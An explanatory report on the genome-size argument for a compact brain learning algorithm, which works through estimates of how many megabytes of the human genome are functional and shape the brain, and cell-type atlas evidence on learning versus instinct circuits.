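# The genome-size argument for a compact brain learning algorithm

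## The argument and the terms it uses

The genome-size argument, used in artificial intelligence and neuroscience, proposes a limit on how complicated the human brain's way of learning can be. The human genome, the full DNA sequence that a person inherits, would take up less than a gigabyte on a disk. A child grows a brain from that inheritance, so the argument concludes that whatever enables the brain to learn must be compact enough to fit inside it. Some researchers also conclude that engineers, or AI systems doing engineers' work, could find a similarly compact program with modest effort, and that AI could then improve abruptly. Others accept the figure for the genome's size but reject most of the conclusions drawn from it.

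### Letters, genes and connections

DNA is a long molecule made of two paired strands. Each position along it is a base pair, which holds one of four chemical letters (adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two bits are enough to specify one of four letters, so a base pair carries at most 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes at 8 bits to the byte. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical. The blog essay *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) puts the difference between one person's genome and a standard reference at about 4 megabytes. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel mistakenly gave the genome's size as 3 gigabytes in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview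 with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. Counting each letter as a whole byte instead of 2 bits would give that figure.

A gene, in the ordinary sense, is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template for making a protein. Other stretches, called regulatory DNA, help switch genes on and off. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genome, so a nerve cell differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes are active. Regulation also lets the genome influence the brain's wiring. As Marblestone explained to Patel, two types of cell can carry surface proteins that make them connect when they touch, without any learning.

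Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and synapses are the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Many synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and much of what a person learns is stored in those changes. The brain has on the order of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Listing the connections at one byte each, which is a low estimate, would take 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times the size of the whole genome. Researchers call this gap the genomic bottleneck. Since the genome cannot list the connections, it has to contain rules that generate them, which is called indirect encoding.

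### A way of learning and the things learned

The difference between a learner and its knowledge is easier to see in software than in biology. *nanoGPT*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduces GPT-2, an early language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text). About 300 lines of code define the network, and about 300 more train it on a large collection of web text. Training takes four days on eight powerful graphics processors and produces a network with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that play roughly the part of synapse strengths. At 40 characters a line, the 600-line script is about 24 kilobytes. At 4 bytes a parameter, the trained model is about 500 megabytes, or roughly 20,000 times larger. The script computed those parameters from the web text, without anyone writing them by hand.

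A learning algorithm is the set of rules by which a brain or a machine changes with experience. In the script, these are the rules for adjusting the parameters, and the values that the parameters end up with are learned content. An innate prior is anything present before experience that favours some conclusions or behaviours over others. The network layout in *nanoGPT* is one, since it makes some patterns easier to learn than others even while every parameter is still random. Living things have much richer priors. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes human infants as having circuits already "primed and ready to learn language", and he attributes the innate structures that animals rely on to DNA. A good prior can raise sample efficiency, meaning that a learner needs less data to reach a given level of skill. People reach adult competence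 with far less text than a language model is trained on, and the goal behind the argument is a machine that can do the same.

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, maps the distinction onto anatomy. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out producing signals no more useful than chance, and becomes useful only by learning within a lifetime. He calls this portion the Learning Subsystem. It consists chiefly of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), the striatum and the cerebellum. The next post in his series, *Two subsystems*, contrasts this with the Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate drives, rewards and reflexes. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone similarly likens the cortex at birth to an untrained neural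 network.

This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes expects many evolutionary psychologists to reject it. A cortex that learns from scratch still has inherited learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, and the definition does not require these to be simple. Byrnes remarks that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts that the cortex is like that.

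### Turing's child machine

The hope that a learning program might be small predates any count of the genome's base pairs. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone might program a computer to converse well enough to pass for a person. He guessed that this would take no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write them. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

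Turing compared the child's brain to a notebook fresh from the stationer's: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there would be so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He also likened the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, since a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

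Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" already contains most of the modern argument, but he only hoped that the mechanism was small. He had no way to measure it, three years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, and he left open whether a builder should make the machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logic from the start.

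### The premises

Sequencing the genome supplied the missing number. With it, the argument runs as follows:

1. The human genome is small, at most about 775 megabytes.
2. Only part of it shapes the brain, so the brain's share is smaller still.
3. The brain's learning algorithm must fit within that share.
4. People or AI systems can find a program that small.
5. Therefore a much more efficient kind of AI could appear suddenly.

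Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premise 2 is partly arithmetic, since the part of the genome that shapes the brain cannot be larger than the whole genome, but the size of that part depends on biology and on what one counts as shaping the brain. Everything from premise 3 onwards is inference.

Michael Nielsen follows the argument as far as premise 4 in "Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?", the appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He starts from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, assumes that half of it concerns the brain, and arrives at 125 million bits, about 16 megabytes. He concludes that the genome must set out the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, and that these "seem likely to be within our ability to collectively grasp". By "collectively" he means that a group of specialists would divide up the material, which is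 equivalent to thirty King James Bibles. He does not believe that a really short program (up to a thousand lines) will ever produce artificial intelligence, although he thinks researchers do well to act as if one might.

Nielsen also discusses the opposite view, held by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence comes from a great many different mechanisms with no single principle behind them. Nielsen is unpersuaded, because different brain regions might still share underlying rules. The size of the genome does not settle the disagreement, because sixteen megabytes has room for either one elegant rule or thousands of unrelated ones. It is far smaller than a list of synapses but far larger than a 24-kilobyte training script.

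Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, carries the argument through to premise 5. He writes that the brain's algorithm has to be "simple enough to fit in our (rather small) genome", yet people with that same unmodified design invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered, and that large language models do not have it. This is so far unproven, because the human brain shows that a physical system can do what people do, but not that the part responsible is simple, and by Byrnes's own account nobody knows how the cortex works.

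Byrnes's version of premise 4 is also narrower than the one in the list. He compares the core to a mathematical proof that looks elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover, so he does not claim that it will be easy to find. He expects that little further research will be needed once a system built on the core first does something impressive, and guesses that AI will far exceed human ability after another 0 to 30 person-years of work. This sudden jump could still be far off.

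Byrnes told a reader that he did not think genome size was the strongest argument for a compact learning algorithm. He considers an argument from what people manage to learn stronger. Nothing in the lives of early humans resembled quantum mechanics, and Byrnes cannot see how a collection of countless special-purpose parts could have come up with it. He thinks a likelier candidate is a method that relies on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things. He considers the case for a brain that learns mostly from scratch stronger still, especially the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Both arguments could hold even if the genome-size argument failed completely, so they need to be assessed separately.

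### What it means for an algorithm to fit

Premise 3 depends on the meaning of "fit", which computer scientists can make exact using description length. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very small description length because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, since it contains no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

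Conditional description length is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing when something else is already given. The measure is useful because programs usually depend on something outside themselves. *nanoGPT* is short partly because it uses PyTorch, a large library of ready-made code. In 2026 Karpathy removed that dependence in *microgpt*, a file he describes as "the complete algorithm" for training a model of this kind. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, counts about 200 lines, which train a toy network of 4,192 parameters. The file still needs the Python language and a set of documents to learn from.

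The same bookkeeping applies to the brain. Let A be some program that learns as people do, let |G| be the length of the brain's share of the genome, and let E be everything the growing body draws on, from the chemistry of the cell to the laws of physics. Writing K for description length, and K(A | E) for the length of A when E comes free, the genome supports this much:

K(A | E) ≤ |G| + c

Here c is a small allowance for the instruction to grow this genome in those surroundings. Someone starting from an empty computer has no such gift, and for that person the bound is looser:

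K(A) ≤ |G| + K(E) + c

The size of the genome does not limit K(E). The physics and chemistry may add little, or most of the detail may be irrelevant to learning, but either conclusion needs its own argument. The inequalities guarantee a program that simulates an embryo growing up, but they do not guarantee a short, separate set of readable learning rules, which is what an engineer would want.

### The critics' reply

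Critics rarely dispute the 775 megabytes. One of their objections is that the figure leaves out the process of growth. A genome works only inside a living cell, within an embryo whose cells divide, move and signal to one another for months. This report uses "unfolding" to mean the whole process by which a genome becomes a working brain, including early experience. A short genome can produce a very long unfolding, just as a short program can run for years, and description length doesn't measure running time. Byrnes points out that the machinery of the cell and the womb is itself a product of the genome, so it adds no independent design. That is a fair reply about the length of the instructions, but it doesn't address how much work it takes to carry them out.

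Another difficulty is that a genome can leave out anything the environment reliably provides, and infants almost everywhere encounter light, gravity, faces and speech. Nielsen himself acknowledges that children need good nutrition and a stimulating environment to achieve their potential. A builder of AI has to supply some substitute for whatever the genome leaves out, and genome size doesn't show how much that is.

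Search cost is the computation, experiments and labour that go into finding a program, as distinct from the program's length. A short program may be very hard to find, because the number of candidates doubles with every added bit, and there are more than 10^30 different strings of 100 bits. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first simple nervous systems to the human one. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post wrote that the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to reach. The example also gives Byrnes some support, because laboratories can share a 30-page guide quickly once it is written.

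Judging the argument requires answering these questions in order, because each answer affects the next. How many of the genome's bits shape the brain, and how many of those go to learning rather than to drives and reflexes? Can so few bits specify so large a network? What does it take to grow a brain from them, and how much does the environment add? How much learning can a small innate prior save? If the learning algorithm still looks short, what would it take to find it?

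## Estimating how much of the genome shapes the brain

Estimating how much of the genome shapes the brain requires three numbers: the information capacity of the whole genome, the fraction of the genome that is functional, and the fraction of that functional part that shapes the brain. Biologists know the first almost exactly and the second to within a factor of about two. Nobody has measured the third, and estimates differ mostly because people guess it differently.

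### Raw capacity

One copy of the genome holds at most 775 megabytes. Everyone inherits two copies, but the second adds only a few megabytes of differences, so doubling the figure to 1.55 gigabytes, as some people do, overstates the total.

Even 775 megabytes is an upper limit, because a letter carries a full 2 bits only if the rest of the sequence doesn't help predict it. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly complete genomes for six ape species and finds that repeats of all kinds make up 53% to 58% of the chromosomes other than X and Y. A compression program would shrink these repeats a good deal. But the next step discards the useless parts of the genome, including most of the repeats, so an estimate that also compresses the genome may count some of the same savings twice.

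### Activity and selection

Biologists have two main ways of deciding which DNA is functional, and the resulting estimates differ about tenfold. The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a large research consortium, tested human cells for biochemical activity, such as a cell copying a stretch of DNA into the related molecule RNA, or a protein attaching to the DNA. About 80% of the genome showed activity in at least one test. Counting all of that DNA as functional would leave 620 megabytes.

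Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, objected that such a figure depends on which experiments researchers run and where they set the statistical cutoff. They also doubted that DNA must be useful if cells copy it into RNA, since cells copy whole genes, including long sections that they cut out before making a protein. The team looked instead for the effects of natural selection. Mutations occur throughout the genome. When a mutation changes a letter that matters, the people or animals carrying it leave fewer descendants on average, and the change tends to disappear. Over millions of years, useful DNA therefore changes more slowly than DNA in which mutations make no difference. Biologists call the slow-changing DNA constrained.

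To measure it, Rands and colleagues aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals and marked every place where one had gained or lost letters. In useless DNA, these changes fall more or less at random, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes contain far more long stretches without such changes than this pattern predicts, and the team used the excess to estimate how much DNA selection has protected. Humans and mice share about 69 million constrained base pairs, and humans and horses about 110 million. Closer relatives share more because lineages gain and lose useful DNA outside the protein-coding parts of genes, half of it in roughly 130 million years by the team's estimate. Extending the trend to zero evolutionary distance, they concluded that selection currently acts on 253 million base pairs, or 8.2% of the human genome, plus or minus about one percentage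 point. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of useful DNA stays constant over time, and they concede that the result may be too high.

Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) got a somewhat higher estimate from a much larger comparison, the Zoonomia project's alignment of genomes from 240 species. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, they scored each position by how much it had changed and compared the scores with those of ancient, defunct repeats, where selection should have no effect. At least 332 million base pairs, or 10.7% of the human genome, had changed less than expected without selection. Earlier estimates ranged from 3% to 12%.

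These percentages depend on the error rate allowed and the genome length used. Christmas and colleagues could individually identify only 101 million constrained letters, 3.26% of the genome, when they allowed one in twenty identifications to be false. Allowing one in five raised the share to 7.56%. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the same 332 million base pairs as 11.6% of the genome because he divides by 2.85 billion.

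The newest estimate comes from genetic differences among living people, in whom harmful variants stay rarer than harmless ones. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to estimate that mutations would do harm in about 7% to 9% of the DNA that does not code for proteins. Around four in five of these harmful mutations would cut a carrier's reproductive success by less than a tenth of a percent. The total agrees well with the figure from species comparisons, which is reassuring because the two methods can fail in different ways. They agree less well on which sites matter, since the 5% of noncoding sites that have changed least across mammals contain fewer than a fifth of the harmful mutations.

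Selection is a better test than biochemical activity for the genome-size argument, which concerns how much information a builder needs. If a stretch of DNA could hold any letters without altering the brain that grows, a description of the brain can leave those letters out. The stretch may matter as a spacer, but recording its length takes only a few bits. Biochemical activity doesn't show that the letters matter. Zoonomia researchers examined 15.6 million sites where transcription factors (proteins that help switch genes on and off) attach to DNA, and Ponting notes that 88% of the sites were not conserved. He concludes that this attachment only rarely regulates a gene.

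At 2 bits each, the 253 million base pairs of Rands and colleagues come to 63 megabytes, and the 332 million of Christmas and colleagues come to 83. Two bits per base pair is an overestimate, because two or three of the four letters often work equally well. At some positions in protein-coding DNA, any of the four letters produces the same protein. Christmas and colleagues could identify constraint at 18.5% of these positions, compared with 74.1% of the positions where every change alters the protein.

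### The brain's part of the functional genome

The 60 to 80 megabytes are hard to divide among the organs because many genes are used in more than one. The most strongly conserved genes in the Zoonomia data include those that process RNA and those of the Wnt system, a set of chemical signals that cells exchange in a growing embryo. Every cell needs the RNA-processing genes, and Wnt signals help form many parts of the body.

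Regulatory DNA is more specialised, but it is still hard to divide cleanly. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved...*, studied DNA that changed unusually fast after the human line split from that of chimpanzees. They found that it can boost gene activity in both developing brain cells and heart muscle cells. Nobody knows enough about much of the rest to try dividing it. About half of the constrained letters that Christmas and colleagues identified individually have no ENCODE annotation. Rands and colleagues suggest that some unannotated sequence may work only in tissues or at stages of development that ENCODE did not examine.

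The brain's share of the genome therefore depends on the counting rule. Counting every letter whose loss would damage the brain gives nearly the whole functional genome, since a neuron that cannot process RNA will die. The share could be very small if we count only letters used nowhere else in the body, but that would leave out machinery the brain needs to grow and learn.

Conditional description length offers a cleaner question. Suppose someone already has, free of charge, the full instructions for growing a body without a brain. How many more bits would that person need to grow the body with its brain? Apart from a small correction,

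K(brain | body) ≈ K(body and brain) − K(body)

Under this rule, shared genes add nothing to the estimate. A new use for an old gene adds only the regulatory DNA that turns it on in the right place, and that can be short. Ponting mentions more than 400,000 unexplained conserved elements outside genes. Their median length is 20 letters, which can hold at most 40 bits.

The conditional rule makes a small share for the brain plausible, but the resulting number may omit information an engineer needs, because an engineer doesn't start with a body. Much of what the rule leaves out is irrelevant to software. A computer has no RNA to process, for example. But if a chemical gradient that shapes the limbs also sets the large-scale layout of the cortex, the rule counts that gradient only toward the limbs, and the engineer still has to supply something that sets the cortex's layout.

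### From 6 to 58 megabytes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this estimate with round numbers. He started with 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes. He assumed that 90% of this is junk, which leaves 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of the rest wires up the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes.

His first supposition is close to what geneticists have since measured, but no measurement supports the second, and the result is directly proportional to it. If 8% of the genome is functional and a tenth of that is for the brain, the result is about 6 megabytes. If 15% is functional and half of that is for the brain, the result is about 58 megabytes, roughly nine times as much. Fifteen percent is the top of a range that geneticists extrapolated from older data, and Rands and colleagues judged that range inflated. Uncertainty about the functional fraction contributes a factor of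 less than 2 to the difference, and uncertainty about the brain's share contributes a factor of 5. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of about 25 megabytes falls between these two results.

Both ends of the range are large for a training program. At 40 characters a line, 6 megabytes is about 150,000 lines of code and 58 megabytes is nearly 1.5 million. The two files that define and train the network in *nanoGPT* total about 600 lines.

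The argument also works without its weakest guess, Yudkowsky's estimate that a tenth of the functional genome shapes the brain. Premise 3 says that the learning algorithm must fit within the brain's share of the genome, and that share cannot exceed the functional part. If we take the measurements of constraint at face value, the functional part sets a ceiling of 60 to 85 megabytes, which is less striking than 7.5 megabytes but far better supported.

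### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

Nielsen's estimate of 16 megabytes, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, doesn't depend on what fraction of the genome is functional. He took the human and chimpanzee genomes to differ at 125 million base pairs, about 4% of the total, and assigned half of that difference to the brain "for the sake of argument".

In the notation above, this is an estimate of K(human brain | chimpanzee brain), so it excludes the information needed to specify a chimpanzee brain. Nielsen acknowledges that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what the two species have in common. He guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the difference, though he calls the view behind this guess "human chauvinism" and offers no further argument for it. If humans and chimpanzees learn by much the same algorithm, his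 16-megabyte estimate leaves out most of the learning algorithm that the argument is about.

The count of 125 million is also out of date. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either cannot be aligned with another ape's or does not match it one to one. These gaps affect 5 to 15 times as many base pairs as single-letter changes do. Even 12.5% of the genome is nearly 390 million base pairs, which would come to 48 megabytes by Nielsen's method.

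That would be a poor use of the new data. The gaps come mostly from repetitive and rearranged regions that earlier sequencing had missed, and partly from the limits of alignment software. They also contain far less information than their length implies. If one species has two copies of a 100,000-base-pair segment and the other has one, the difference is 100,000 base pairs long, but an instruction to copy the segment takes only a few dozen bits.

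Counting only DNA that lines up well gives a much smaller difference. *MUMmer4* (2018), a paper on a program for aligning genomes, reports a difference of 1.93% across 2.78 billion aligned base pairs, or about 54 million base pairs. It cites 1.23% across 2.4 billion, or about 30 million, from the original chimpanzee genome paper. The raw difference between the species therefore ranges from about 30 million to several hundred million base pairs, depending on what one compares.

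Nielsen's estimate needs two more corrections, one that raises it and one that lowers it. First, his 2 bits per difference identify the new letter but not its position. If about one letter in eighty has changed and the changes are scattered, locating each one takes roughly 8 more bits. Second, he assumes that every difference matters. Luo and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of mutations separate the two species, and think that probably only a small fraction contribute much to human traits. If 8.2% of Nielsen's differences matter, the same share as for the genome overall, his 16 megabytes shrink to 1.3, not counting the bits for position.

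The 1,596 fast-changing regions that Luo and colleagues identified are smaller still, covering about 1.7 million base pairs, or 0.4 megabytes. These regions are candidates rather than a complete list, since important changes also occur elsewhere, and many of them changed fast partly because they mutate easily. Still, the extra genetic information needed to get from a chimpanzee's brain to a person's could well be only a megabyte or so, though how much the chimpanzee's brain itself requires is unknown.

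### How much information selection can gather and keep

Population genetics offers a check that doesn't depend on reading the sequence. Selection adds information to a genome through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, and those differences are limited because an animal can have only so many young. This limit on selection might imply a limit on the genome's useful content.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made this argument in 1961, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He measured genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, so an arrangement with one chance in 1,024 holds 10 bits. He estimated the rate of gain from how much reproduction a population loses as better gene variants replace old ones, and got about 0.29 bits per generation. With one generation a year, the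 500 million years since the Cambrian period would yield 145 million bits, or about 18 megabytes, for the entire organism.

Yudkowsky reached a similar figure in his 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* by estimating how much information selection can maintain against mutation. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million each generation, so a genome with 100 million useful letters would pick up about one harmful error per birth. If removing each error takes one death ("one mutation, one death"), selection could not protect many more letters than that. At 2 bits a letter, everything that specifies a human being would have to fit into 25 megabytes. He thought evolution probably reached this bound early in the history of animals and has since replaced old complexity with new.

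The measurements of constraint count against Yudkowsky's bound because they put two to three times as many base pairs under selection as it allows, even though these two results look like confirmation because they fall among the other estimates. One weak point in the bound is the principle of one mutation, one death. Sexual reproduction shuffles harmful mutations, so some offspring inherit many and others few, and a single death can remove several.

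Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the question on a firmer footing. They compare how probable each outcome of evolution is with selection, ψ, and without it, φ. The information that selection has added is

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ / φ)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If selection fixes n letters exactly and leaves the rest to chance, D comes to 2n bits, as it should. Writing N for the number of individuals and C for the average cost of selection, they proved that the gain in one generation obeys

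ΔD ≤ kNC

with k equal to 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species whose parents both undergo selection. The cost C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is 0 when all have the same prospects and 1 when half the population produces all the young.

The older limits lacked the factor N. Kimura's calculation assumed that a favoured variant was certain to spread. A new variant is certain to take over in a single generation only if its carriers alone breed, and each unit of cost then yields one bit. When selection only shifts the odds, a unit of cost can yield up to N bits. For an effective population of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03, Hledík and colleagues calculate a bound of 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's rate. Over a million generations, that could amount to 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes. They think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection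 was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains.

Keeping information also has a low cost when selection is weak. With one error per 100 million letters, strong selection can maintain about 69 million bits, or 9 megabytes, for each unit of cost. Weak selection in a population of 10,000 could in theory maintain around a trillion bits, more than a hundred times what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues have no general proof for maintenance, and they warn that the real figure would be lower because genes interact and neighbouring genes are inherited together. Even so, population genetics no longer sets a limit below those that come from comparing sequences.

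Hledík and colleagues also show how a count of constrained letters can be wrong. They simulated 1,000 sites that all influenced a single trait, with selection so weak that each site held only 0.088 bits. Few of those sites would look unusual individually, but together they held 88 bits and moved the trait far from its value under chance alone. They therefore suggest that DNA without detectable selection could contain considerable information in total, while DNA under detectable selection probably holds less than 2 bits per base pair. The first effect would raise the estimate of 60 to 85 megabytes, the second would lower it, and nobody has worked out which is larger. Di and colleagues found that most harmful mutations are only slightly harmful and lie outside the most conserved sites, which suggests that information could be spread thinly across many sites in people too.

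### The estimates compared

The figures below count different things, so their average would mean nothing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Size in megabytes | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | One copy of the genome | 775 | Every letter is worth a full 2 bits |
| ENCODE, 80% active | Whole organism | 620 | Any biochemical activity counts as function |
| Christmas and colleagues, 10.7% constrained | Whole organism | 83 | Each constrained letter holds 2 bits |
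| Rands and colleagues, 8.2% constrained | Whole organism | 63 | The trend across species extends to the present |
| High combination, 15% × 50% | Brain | 58 | Half of functional DNA belongs to the brain |
| Yudkowsky, 10% × 10% | Brain wiring | 7.5 | A tenth of functional DNA wires the brain |
| Low combination, 8% × 10% | Brain | 6 | A tenth of functional DNA belongs to the brain |
| Nielsen, human–chimpanzee difference | Upgrade from a chimpanzee's brain | 16 | Every difference matters, and half concern the brain |
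| The same, with 8.2% of differences functional | Upgrade from a chimpanzee's brain | 1.3 | Differences are as often functional as other DNA |
| Kimura's rate over 500 million years | Whole organism, information gained | 18 | Favoured variants are certain to spread |
| Yudkowsky's 2007 post | Whole organism, information kept | 25 | Each harmful mutation costs one death |
| Hledík and colleagues, hypothetical case | Whole organism, gained in a million generations | 75 | Selection stays weak and keeps its direction |

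## Dividing the brain's share between learning, drives and reflexes

The ceiling of 60 to 85 megabytes covers everything a person inherits, and the part that shapes the brain has to specify much more than learning. Babies breathe and suck without being taught, and the inherited code also determines which muscles contract when a person vomits. Byrnes uses the vomiting example to reassure engineers that they can leave that program out and still build a machine that thinks. How much they can leave out depends on how the brain's share is divided between learning, drives and reflexes.

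Let B be the brain's share of the genome. Let L be the part used only for learning, S the part used only for drives and reflexes, and M the machinery that both need, such as the genes for building synapses. Then

B = L + S + M

A limit on B also limits L + M, but only loosely. With B at 20 megabytes, for example, everything needed for learning would have to fit into 5 megabytes if S took up 15, but could fill 18 if S took up 2. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The equation also assumes that learning rules and inborn structure can be cleanly separated, which is disputed.

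### A small learner with many instincts

Byrnes and Marblestone expect S to be much larger than L. According to Byrnes, the Learning Subsystem's code contains several learning algorithms, some network layouts, and settings that vary with place and age. The Steering Subsystem's code has to calculate rewards, regulate the heart and run a long list of reflexes.

Marblestone explained to Patel why the genetic instructions for learning might be short. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, repeats one kind of layer many times, so a program for eight layers is hardly longer than a program for three. If the cortex also repeats one design, evolution can enlarge it with few extra instructions. Reflexes can reuse instructions much less. A circuit that makes an animal flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards it doesn't help the animal taste salt or recognise a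 friend, so each of these abilities needs its own instructions.

Research on rodents gives the idea some support. Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, parenting and social behaviour. He expects the same in people and argues that even compassion and the desire for justice come from drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, S includes much of what makes people sociable, as well as reflexes such as flinching.

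### Counting cell types

Marblestone also suggests checking this division by comparing the number of cell types in different regions. If neurons in inborn circuits find their partners by surface proteins, each kind of neuron needs its own set of proteins, so regions full of such circuits should contain more cell types than regions that learn from scratch.

Biologists now count cell types by reading the RNA in individual cells, which reveals the genes each cell is using. Software then sorts cells with similar patterns into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate type. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) profiled about 7 million cells from mouse brains. The 4 million that passed quality checks formed 5,322 clusters, all but 117 of them neuronal.

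The cortex's excitatory neurons, which tend to make other neurons fire, account for only 517 clusters, even counting the hippocampus and smell areas. Its inhibitory neurons belong to a group of 1,051 clusters that also covers the striatum and nearby structures. So the cortex has at most about 1,570 types, and probably far fewer. The groups dominated by the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 3,875 clusters, though they also include some neurons from the amygdala and cerebellum. The team profiled far more cells from the cortex than from those regions, so uneven sampling doesn't explain the gap.

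A second mouse atlas gives much the same result. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations and found 4,998 clusters. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the hindbrain. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two atlases' cluster counts by region, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

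Human brains show the same pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* summarises a census that sorted more than three million nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. One loosely related group of neurons, concentrated in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, made up less than 9% of the sampled cells but more than a third of the subclusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) quotes Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the census, as saying the team was "a bit surprised" by the diversity of the brainstem.

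These regions may be even more diverse than the counts suggest. Their cell types change over very short distances, so a survey can easily miss rare ones, and the samples in *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* cover only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes a set of standardised atlases of human, macaque, marmoset and mouse brains, which should allow better comparisons between species. The consortium making them has started with the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) describes this work as groundwork for an atlas of the whole primate brain.

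### Why cell types are a poor measure of bits

The regional pattern looks solid, but it is little help in estimating megabytes, partly because the number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* sorts the same cells into 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 clusters, depending on the level of detail. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the number of proposed types in one family of inhibitory cortical neurons doubled or tripled from one study to the next. Comparing regions within a single atlas avoids some of this problem, because the atlas uses the same method for every region.

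Cell types differ in how distinct they are. Yao and colleagues found that the many clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain closely resemble one another, while the cortex has fewer clusters with larger differences between them. A small change in regulatory DNA might be enough to distinguish two similar types. They also found more types in single cortical areas than in many individual clumps of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These lower regions are diverse mainly because they contain so many small clumps, each with its own types. That fits Marblestone's picture of many separate circuits, but it doesn't mean each circuit takes a lot of genetic information to specify.

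Naming a cell type takes very little information. Langlieb and colleagues could identify a typical type by a combination of three genes. Choosing three of a mouse's roughly 20,000 genes takes about 40 bits, so labels for 5,000 types would fit into 25 kilobytes, about as much as 4,000 words of plain text. Most of the genetic information must go into making a cell adopt its type and specifying what the cell then does, and a count of types doesn't measure either. A single type of cortical neuron with an elaborate learning rule could require more DNA than a hundred types of brainstem neuron that each trigger one muscle.

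Humans and chimpanzees are a good test of whether the number of cell types measures a brain's complexity. Axios reports that researchers found the same cell types in both species, but in different proportions and with differences in the activity of a few hundred genes, some apparently involved in wiring. By a count of cell types, the two brains are equally complicated despite these differences.

Marblestone suggested a better measure to Patel. It would compare how much of the genome two groups of genes take up: those that distinguish the Steering Subsystem's cell types and govern their wiring, and those that distinguish one cortical area from another. Patel asked for such a figure, but Marblestone did not have one.

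### How uniform the cortex is

For L to be small, the cortex must also reuse its design across areas for vision, hearing and planning. Jorstad, Close and colleagues, in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), tested part of this idea by comparing eight areas of the human cortex, using more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from five donors. They sorted the cells into 24 broad subclasses and found every subclass in every area. Most of the cortex has six layers. Some areas seem under the microscope to lack the fourth, but even those contained the kind of neuron that normally fills it.

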